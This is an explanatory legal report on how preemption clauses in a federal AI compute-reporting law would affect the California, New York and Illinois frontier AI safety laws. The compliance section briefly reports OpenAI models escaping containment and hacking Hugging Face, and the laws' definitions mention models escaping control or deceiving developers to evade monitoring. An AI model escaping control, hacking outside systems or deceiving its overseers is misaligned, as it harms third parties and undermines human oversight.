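# Preemption clauses in a federal AI compute reporting law, and what they would do to state frontier AI laws

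## What preemption is, and the clauses Congress can choose from

Congress and a state legislature can both regulate the same company for the same conduct. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires judges in every state to follow them even when state law conflicts. Banks, airlines, drug makers and car manufacturers all operate under federal statutes that preempt some state rules and spare others. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, summarizes the main arguments over how much state law such statutes should preempt. Supporters of broad preemption want one national rule and trust federal agencies to have the expertise to write it. Opponents value state experimentation and the accountability of governments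 closer to their voters, and they count on state courts to catch harms that a federal agency failed to foresee.

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more computation than a legal threshold, to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Congress has enacted no equivalent law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but as of July 2026 no member had introduced it.

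Congress could require compute reporting, which is a duty to tell a government about training runs, computing clusters or large cloud customers above a set size. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, counted in operations. No federal statute requires this reporting. A statute that did would also have to settle what happens to state frontier AI laws, usually in a sentence or two, and those sentences could matter more to the states than the reporting duty itself.

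### Express and implied preemption

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute contains a clause that describes the state laws it displaces. If the statute has no such clause, or the clause does not cover the state law in question, a court may still find implied preemption in the statute's structure and purpose. The two forms of implied preemption are conflict preemption and field preemption.

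The clearest case of conflict preemption is when nobody can obey both federal and state law. In a standard example repeated by the Congressional Research Service, federal law bans the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state bans the sale of those with less than 8 percent, so no grower can lawfully sell avocados in that state. Two reporting duties would seldom conflict in this way, because a company can file both reports. They would if, for example, a federal order required a company to keep a figure secret and a state order required it to publish that figure.

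Courts also find a conflict where a state law is merely an obstacle to what Congress set out to do, which is a much looser test. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted its agencies' purchases from companies doing business with Burma, while Congress had imposed its own sanctions. The state argued that it shared Congress's goals, but it lost because the extra pressure upset what the Court called Congress's "calibration of force" and weakened the President's position in diplomacy.

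Field preemption reaches further, displacing even state rules that agree with federal law. It applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, or when the federal interest in the subject is dominant enough. In the leading case, *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), Pennsylvania required aliens to register with the state, pay a fee and carry a card, while a federal law required them to register with the federal government. The Court struck down the Pennsylvania law, reasoning that the treatment of foreigners was closely tied to core federal responsibilities and that Congress had enacted a complete scheme.

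A developer that wanted to avoid a state's compute reporting requirement could cite *Hines* and *Crosby*, especially if Congress justified its own law on national security grounds, but the argument would be hard to win. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has refused to infer field preemption from a detailed regulatory scheme alone, since Congress often writes detailed laws without meaning to exclude the states. The Court has also been more willing to uphold state laws that apply to all businesses than laws aimed at the regulated industry. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), it let antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines for that reason. *Oneok* would not help states defend frontier AI laws, because those laws single out AI developers.

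State lawyers can also invoke the presumption against preemption, under which courts should not read a federal statute to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress made that purpose clear. How much the presumption would help them is uncertain. The Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone in some cases and ignored it in others, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. By 2023 several federal appeals courts had treated that suggestion as a rule, and one had declined to. A drafter therefore cannot assume that a court will resolve vague wording in the states' favor.

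### Ceilings, floors, savings, equivalence and sunsets

A *ceiling* forbids states to require more than federal law does on a given subject. In a compute reporting statute it might read: "No State may impose any requirement for compute reports that is in addition to or different from the requirements of this Act." Congress has used this formula for pesticide labels, meat inspection and medical devices. The formula preempts a state rule that requires more, even if a company could easily comply with both governments. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that such a clause preempted California's slaughterhouse rules.

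A *floor* sets a federal minimum and lets states require more, as in "Nothing in this Act prevents a State from requiring reports that are more detailed, more frequent or due sooner." The federal hazardous waste statute similarly allows more stringent state rules. Some consumer finance statutes achieve the same result by displacing only state laws that are "inconsistent" with federal law and specifying that a law giving consumers greater protection is not inconsistent.

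A *savings clause* lists state laws or powers that the statute leaves in force. One common version would read: "Compliance with this Act does not relieve any person of liability under State common law." This may limit the statute's preemptive effect, or it may mean only that a company can obey federal law and still be negligent under state law. The Congressional Research Service finds the law of savings clauses poorly developed, with results that depend on the exact words. The broadest versions provide that nothing in the statute "may be construed to preempt or supersede" a class of state laws, and courts have generally applied these as written.

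An *equivalence clause* lets a company satisfy one government's requirement by meeting another's comparable requirement: "A developer that files a report under this Act and sends a copy to the State satisfies any State law requiring substantially the same report." Congress could also accept a state filing in place of the federal one. Either version removes duplicate paperwork while preserving the state's claim to the information. Most of the litigation would be over the meaning of "substantially the same."

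A *sunset* ends a provision on a fixed date: "This section ceases to have effect three years after enactment." The Great American AI Act draft uses a three-year term. The 2025 moratorium, a bar on state AI regulation that the Senate struck from a budget bill, would have lasted ten years (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The effect of a sunset depends on which provision expires. When the bar on state law expires, the states regain their powers. If the federal reporting duty expired and the bar remained, nobody would collect reports.

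Congress can combine these clauses, and usually does. For example, a law may set a ceiling on one subject, include a savings clause for another, and apply a sunset to both.

### How trigger words change the reach of a clause

The phrase that connects a preemption clause to its subject can affect the clause's reach more than the choice between a ceiling and an outright ban. "Relating to" is the broadest phrase in common use. Under ERISA, the federal pension and benefits statute, and the statute that deregulated airlines, the Supreme Court has held that a state law relates to a subject if it has a "connection with" the subject or makes "reference to" it. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Court held that ERISA's language preempted a state reporting requirement, so Vermont could not make employers' self-funded health plans send claims data to a state database. Justice Scalia once complained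 of the phrase that "everything is related to everything else." The Court limits its reach by looking to each statute's purpose, and state laws with only a remote effect on the subject survive.

Under the "reference to" test, a state law can be preempted even if it is meant to support the federal scheme. In *Mackey v. Lanier Collection Agency* (1988), the Supreme Court held that ERISA preempted a Georgia statute protecting funds in ERISA plans from garnishment because the statute mentioned those plans, although it aimed to further ERISA's purposes. Suppose Congress barred state laws "relating to compute reports under this Act," and a state then required a safety framework from every developer that must file such a report. Under *Mackey*'s reasoning, the reference to the federal reports would expose the state law to preemption. The state would be safer imposing the same duty with its own threshold.

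A narrower clause can still name a whole subject. The federal railroad safety statute lets states regulate until there is a federal rule "covering the subject matter," and in *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993) the Court took this to mean that the federal rule must substantially subsume the subject. Federal speed limits therefore displaced a claim that a train had been going too fast, but federal rules on grade crossings did not displace a claim from the same accident about missing warning devices.

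"Regulating" covers fewer state laws than "relating to" because it leaves out those only loosely connected to the subject. The 2025 moratorium used it, for state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." The word leaves open whether a court should judge a state law by its text or by its effect. A state might, for example, ban the sale of any model whose training no outside auditor has checked. The text of that law regulates sales, but its effect is to regulate training, because a developer can comply only by changing how it trains. Bullock calls the two approaches facial and functional, and he expects courts to apply a functional test to the phrase "specifically regulating" in the Great American AI Act draft. As an example of wording that calls for a facial test, he cites the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal statute on commercial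 email, which displaces state law that "expressly regulates" the subject. Under that wording, the sales ban would have a good chance of surviving, but a law that openly set rules for training would not.

What a clause preempts also depends on the noun it uses for state law. The Court has generally read a bar on state "requirements" to include duties that judges and juries impose through lawsuits, such as a duty to warn. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it read a bar on "a law or regulation" about boat safety to cover only what legislatures and agencies enact, so an injured person could still sue. A drafter who wants to stop states from writing AI rules but still allow negligence suits has good reason to copy the boat statute.

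### Why a savings clause may fail, and a duplicate duty may survive

*Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000) shows how far implied preemption can extend beyond a statute's text. The plaintiffs argued that Honda had been negligent in building a car without a driver's-side airbag. The federal auto safety statute had a preemption clause that barred state safety standards not identical to federal ones. It also had a savings clause, which said that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law." Reading the two clauses together, the Supreme Court concluded that the preemption clause did not bar the lawsuit, because otherwise the savings clause would have had no lawsuits to preserve.

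Honda won even though the savings clause preserved common-law suits as a class. The Supreme Court held that the clause did not bar "the ordinary working of conflict pre-emption principles," and that this suit was preempted because it stood in the way of a particular federal objective. The Department of Transportation had deliberately given carmakers a choice among airbags and other passive restraints to hold down costs, encourage new designs and let the public get used to airbags gradually. A state-law duty to install an airbag would have taken that choice away.

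The Court declined to extend *Geier* in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Federal rules again gave carmakers a choice, this time between two kinds of rear seatbelt, but the Court let the lawsuit go ahead because offering that choice had not been a significant aim of the regulation. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, has rejected obstacle preemption altogether, arguing that it lets courts strike down state laws for conflicting with purposes that appear nowhere in a statute's text. The Congressional Research Service described this in 2023 as a minority view.

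Savings clauses can protect state law when the dispute is only about the reach of the express clause. In the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), a man who lost his leg in a truck collision sued the broker that had hired the trucking company despite its poor federal safety rating. The federal statute preempts state laws "related to" the prices, routes and services of brokers, but it preserves the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles." All nine justices gave those words their ordinary meaning and let the claim proceed. For a compute reporting law, *Geier* and *Montgomery* together suggest that a savings clause should name the state laws it protects, and that the legislative and regulatory record matters too. If committee reports and agency rules described a federal duty deliberately kept light so that developers would face nothing more,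 a developer might have a *Geier* defense.

A ceiling may displace less state law than the states fear. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers blamed Dow's weedkiller for damage to their crops. Dow argued that the federal pesticide statute blocked their claims because it bars state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a state requirement "equivalent to, and fully consistent with" the federal standard is neither additional nor different, so it survives. The state doesn't need to match the federal penalties either. The pesticide statute gives injured users no right to compensation, but its ceiling didn't stop Texas from providing one. A state could therefore copy a federal reporting duty word for word and let its own attorney general sue developers who ignore it.

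The Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) has since made the comparison stricter. John Durnell won more than $1 million from a Missouri jury, which found that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on its weedkiller Roundup. He argued that Missouri and federal law required the same thing, an adequate warning. Seven justices said this compared the two laws far too generally. The Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed Roundup and approved a label without a cancer warning. Because Monsanto had to use that label, Missouri's duty differed from the federal one. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, saw no inconsistency between the federal and state requirements.

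After *Durnell*, much depends on what the federal agency does with the reports. If the Department of Commerce prescribed the contents of a compute report and approved each one, a state could not use an identically worded statute to demand an extra item. If the department only received the reports, the state's position would be closer to that of the farmers in *Bates*, who complained about whether the product worked, which the agency had not reviewed when it approved the label.

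### Two constitutional limits

Congress may displace state law only through rules for private parties. It may not order states to legislate or to administer a federal program. The modern statement of this limit is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting because Congress was dictating what laws state legislatures could pass. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains the Court's distinction between preempting state law while regulating private actors and issuing commands to state governments.

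The distinction between commanding states and regulating private companies depends partly on what a statute does and partly on how courts read it. The airline statute provides that no state shall "enact or enforce any law" related to airline prices. That sounds like a command to states, but the Court reads it as giving airlines a right to set prices subject only to federal constraints. A ceiling in a compute reporting law would easily pass under this approach, since it would tell developers which reports they owe and free them from any others. Hung contends that the 2025 moratorium strained the constitutional limits because it shut states out whether or not their laws conflicted with anything federal. The airline statute is a partial counterexample, since it also freed companies from state rules, but it did so as part of a long-standing federal scheme for the industry.

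Under *Murphy*, Congress could not require a state emergency agency to collect federal compute reports or check them for errors. It could offer states money to do this work. It could also let states regulate an activity only if they conform to federal standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) notes.

The other limit binds the states even if Congress never acts. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The test for excessive burdens, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), is hard for challengers to meet. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state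 would have a strong defense for a reporting law that treats local and distant developers alike. It would have a weaker one if it tried to supervise training in another state's data centers, and Bullock doubts, partly for constitutional reasons, that a New York agency could regulate California software companies as closely as the Department of Commerce could. Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise violate this limit, but the Court requires an unmistakably clear statement, and an ordinary savings clause usually isn't clear enough.

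### One reporting law under different clauses

Suppose Congress passes a statute whose only requirement is that every developer tell the Department of Commerce about each training run above 10^26 operations, the size at which the current state laws begin to apply. Suppose also that a state requires the same developers to report those runs to state officials and to publish a safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Whether each state requirement survives depends on the preemption clause Congress includes in the statute.

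| Clause in the federal statute | State duty to report the same runs | State duty to publish a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption clause | Survives unless a court finds conflict or field preemption | Very likely survives |
| Ceiling on "compute reports" | Survives if identical to the federal duty; any extra item falls | Survives |
| Bar on state laws "relating to frontier models" | Falls | Falls |
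| The same bar, with a savings clause for generally applicable law | Falls | Falls, though negligence suits and consumer protection law remain |
| Floor | Survives, even if stricter | Survives |
| Equivalence clause for compute reports | The federal filing satisfies it | Survives, since the federal filing contains no framework |
| Bar on state laws "relating to frontier models," with a three-year sunset | Falls for three years | Falls for three years |

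The ceiling on "compute reports" does not affect the safety framework, because it forbids only additional requirements *for compute reports*, and a published account of risk controls is not a compute report. The pesticide statute works the same way. Its ceiling covers labeling and packaging, and the Supreme Court remarked in *Durnell* that a state can still ban Roundup even though it cannot add a word to the product's label. Congress does not need a savings clause to get this result, although one that named safety frameworks would shorten the argument in court.

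The safety framework could still be challenged in court. If the state required the framework to disclose the size of each training run, that part would look like a compute report, and a court might strike it while leaving the rest. A developer could also rely on *Geier* to argue that Congress meant its single duty to be the only one. With a statute this limited, that argument should fail, because a duty to report the size of a training run reflects no evident decision about how developers should describe their safety practices, and the state would therefore not be obstructing any such decision.

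If the statute let the Department of Commerce decide what a compute report must contain, and the department later asked for a description of risk assessments, the subject of "compute reports" would arguably include part of what the state makes developers publish. *Durnell* gave preemptive force to the agency's determinations as well as the statute's text, because the pesticide ceiling protects requirements imposed "under" the law. If a compute reporting statute used similar wording, a ceiling that spared the state's safety framework at enactment could begin to displace it years later without another vote in Congress.

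## The state laws at stake: California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the hypothetical state above, no actual state yet requires developers to report each large training run. California, New York and Illinois use compute only to decide which developers their laws cover.

California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, after vetoing its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

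New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment, S. 8828, replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

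Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its main duties start a year later. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. In early December 2026, California's law was the only one of the three in force.

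### Who must comply

All three laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward the 10^26-operation threshold. New York's original bill would have added a second test of more than $100 million in computing costs, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

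A company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer." If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer," and most of the duties apply only to these companies. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty provisions cover only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and face no civil penalty under any of the three laws.

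The states also share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

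New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and the state's Empire AI research consortium.

### What developers must publish, report and file

Each law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. The topics include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

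Developers must issue a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic product information: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Separately, they must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but need the state agency's agreement to do so in New York and Illinois.

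California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start before discovery, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. All three also exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

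The remaining differences are larger.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
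| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership filing | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Power to add reporting duties by rule | No | Yes | No general power |

Even California's maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to it. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties.

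Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents and may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not the section on incident reports.

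New York and Illinois both require developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers also pay a share of the cost of running the program, and face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. The California law gives strong protection to those who do. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have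 dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower statute to prohibit retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law.

Lawyers disagree about how much these differences matter. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, with Illinois following the definitions and thresholds of the other two states. The texts support Davis Wright Tremaine's view, since whole paragraphs are identical and a developer could publish one framework for all three states. The patchwork view may prove right later, because New York's financial services office can add reporting and publication requirements by rule, without another vote in the legislature.

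### Which duties involve compute

The 10^26 threshold determines who is covered, but developers do not have to publish or report how many operations they used to train a model, which chips they used or where they trained it. Cloud companies do not have to report large customers. SB 53 plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the law places no requirements on developers and depends on funding from the legislature.

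The ownership filing comes closest to compute reporting. Only companies that have passed both the compute and revenue thresholds have to file, and New York and Illinois must publish the names of those that do. The public will therefore learn that a company has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, but not the size of any training run.

New York's office can go further by rule and require more information to promote safety and transparency, plausibly including a figure for training compute. A federal ceiling on compute reports would stop New York from requiring that figure unless federal law also required it.

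Congress could also influence the states' compute threshold without preempting state law. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the department to align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would have to consider recommending the same number, though the legislature would still have to enact the change.

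A federal clause about *model development* would preempt different state duties from one about compute reports. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current ownership filing. This expressly makes the filing a condition of development, so it would be vulnerable even under the facial test that Bullock describes. The transparency report is due on release, so a state could argue that it regulates deployment. The framework is harder to classify because it covers security and internal use as well as the decision to release.

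### How each law treats federal law and local rules

Under SB 53's equivalence clause for incident reports, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own requirements. The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

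A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Because guidance documents qualify, California could make a voluntary federal standard binding on the developers that choose it. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent, and the state duty would then apply in full again. Under ordinary preemption, a state cannot revive a law that Congress has displaced when federal rules weaken.

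The New York clause is nearly the same, but it also requires a developer using a federal standard to send New York a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities. California's clause has no such requirement, so if the state's office designates a federal standard, it could stop receiving reports from the developers that choose that standard.

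The Illinois clause is broader but has stricter conditions. The state's emergency management agency "shall" designate qualifying federal standards, while California and New York "may" do so. A developer that follows the designated standard can satisfy the entire Illinois act, including, on a literal reading, the ownership filing. However, the federal standard must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, covering both catastrophic risk assessment and incident reporting.

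A federal law that required only compute reports would not qualify in any of the three states, because it would not require incident reports. If Congress copied the states' definition of a critical safety incident and set a ten-day deadline, California could accept the federal report in place of its own, since ten days is stricter than California's fifteen. New York and Illinois would have good reason to refuse. If Congress shortened the deadline to 48 hours, New York could accept the federal report too, but Illinois could not unless the federal law also required audits. Federal bills modeled on the state laws would have to qualify separately in each state, unless Congress preempted the state duties.

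The three states have no federal statute to designate yet, though a federal regulation or guidance document could in principle qualify. The New York and Illinois clauses do not take effect until January 2027.

SB 53 defers to federal law in two further ways. It does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law," which the Supremacy Clause would require anyway. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A defense contract that forbade a developer to disclose an incident involving a classified system could therefore override the California reporting duty without any act of Congress.

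California and Illinois have both preempted local rules on frontier AI. California's SB 53 displaces local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that are "specifically related to" how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois's preemption is broader because it makes regulating frontier models an exclusive state power, whatever the kind of risk. New York's RAISE Act has no such provision, so New York City could try to regulate frontier developers, subject to the state's ordinary limits on local power.

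### What compliance has shown so far

The first prominent test of SB 53's reporting duty came in 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

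A break-in at another company that injures nobody and causes modest losses will usually fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, subject to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

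New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their 72-hour reporting rules would not have required a report either. This weakens the argument that federal preemption would deprive the public of early warning of AI incidents, at least under the reporting duties the states have now. A federal law that copied the states' definition would have the same gap nationwide.

Critics make a similar complaint about safety frameworks. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore comply with a thin framework. It may have reason to prefer one, since the state can penalize it for breaking its own commitments and vague commitments are hard to break. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds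 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, and it expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Defenders of the law see its narrow scope as an advantage. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experimentation and lets states base rules on demonstrated risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

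New York and Illinois have partly addressed the critics' objections. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording gives its attorney general a better case against a vague framework. Illinois's auditors will provide the regular check that California lacks, but they may have to report that a company complied even if the framework it followed was weak.

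California's law may also become more useful as the state implements it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the state can still choose how detailed frameworks should be and how to handle incident reports. They argue that the law's main value is the evidence it generates for later policy, including federal policy, and that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Little of that evidence is public so far. California's first annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports are due starting January 1, 2027, New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due in 2029. As of early December 2026, there appeared to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 and no court challenge to it.

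### States that may follow

Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced bills built around safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists these bills and the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus. If the bills follow the same template as those laws, they would mostly add more filings of the same kind.

California may move away from the template. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in late 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies building the most advanced models. Requirements like these would affect how a company trains its models everywhere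 and would give developers a much stronger argument for a single federal rule than the difference between 15 days and 72 hours does.

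## The 2025 moratorium and executive order: preemption without federal duties

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation on May 22, 2025, before any of the three frontier laws existed. The moratorium was in section 43201(c) of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Newsom signed SB 53 four months later. If the House version had become law in July 2025, California could still have enacted SB 53, but it could not have enforced it before July 2035.

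### What section 43201(c) would have stopped

The moratorium would have barred any state or "political subdivision" from enforcing, for ten years, a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The law firm Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now* calls it an attempt to prohibit nearly all state and local regulation of AI. The bar would have covered cities and counties, which are political subdivisions. Hung uses Portland, which has its own AI law, to show what local governments stood to lose.

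The moratorium's text barred states and cities from enforcing protections against AI harms, but not from passing them. *Stop AI Preemption*, Branch's briefing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, warned that no state or city could "pass or enforce" such protections.

The bill exempted laws that removed obstacles to AI, generally applicable laws that treated AI like other technology doing the same job, and provisions with criminal penalties. Supporters relied heavily on the exception for generally applicable laws. One told The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that the exception protected state laws on privacy and children's online safety. Tennessee's attorney general disputed this, citing the moratorium's broad definitions.

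The moratorium would probably have preempted state frontier AI laws. Even if a duty to publish a safety framework neither limits nor restricts a model, the words "or otherwise regulating" would likely have covered it. On that reading, the moratorium would also have preempted requirements for transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal use, ownership filings and Illinois's annual audit. The New York Law Journal (2025) listed laws meant to "promote transparency" among those the moratorium would have preempted. The exceptions would not have helped, because these duties single out AI developers and carry civil penalties. A state might have kept a reporting duty by making it a crime not to report, but that would have worked against the bill's aim of lightening regulation.

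The whistleblower sections would have had a better chance of surviving because they govern how an employer treats its staff, which is quite different from regulating a model. They apply only to frontier developers, though, whereas whistleblower statutes that cover every employer would have survived as generally applicable law.

Congress would not have replaced the state duties with federal ones. According to the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, which reprints the bill, other parts of section 43201 dealt with replacing the Commerce Department's old business systems with commercial AI and improving its cybersecurity. No developer would have owed the federal government a report on a training run, a safety framework or an incident. The moratorium would have created a regulatory vacuum, with neither state nor federal rules, from the first day. In banking and vehicle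 emissions, similar gaps opened only after existing federal rules weakened.

Preemption without federal regulation has respectable precedents. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state rules on airline rates, routes and services and also cut federal regulation of them. But Congress did this after decades of experience with air travel, and it left state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing in place. Bullock objects that the moratorium combined almost unlimited scope with no federal policy. If Congress had imposed the same bar in the early years of electric power, he argues, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

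He takes seriously the opposing argument that early regulation can lock in bad rules and that a polarized Congress may not get many chances to preempt state laws one category at a time. But in November 2025 he judged that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers, so the harm the moratorium was meant to prevent remained speculative.

### Ten years, then five, then none

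In the Senate, supporters renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," added exceptions and cut it from ten years to five. They also tied it to new money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) Program, which pays for internet connections. The moratorium would then have been a condition on federal funding rather than outright preemption, so a state could have kept its AI laws by turning down the money.

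California could easily have afforded to refuse the broadband money. The Daily Signal put the state's share at $1.9 billion and its annual budget at about $327 billion, so the grant was worth about 0.6 percent of one year's spending. The moratorium's supporters complained most about California's laws, but the compromise would have put less pressure on California than on any other state.

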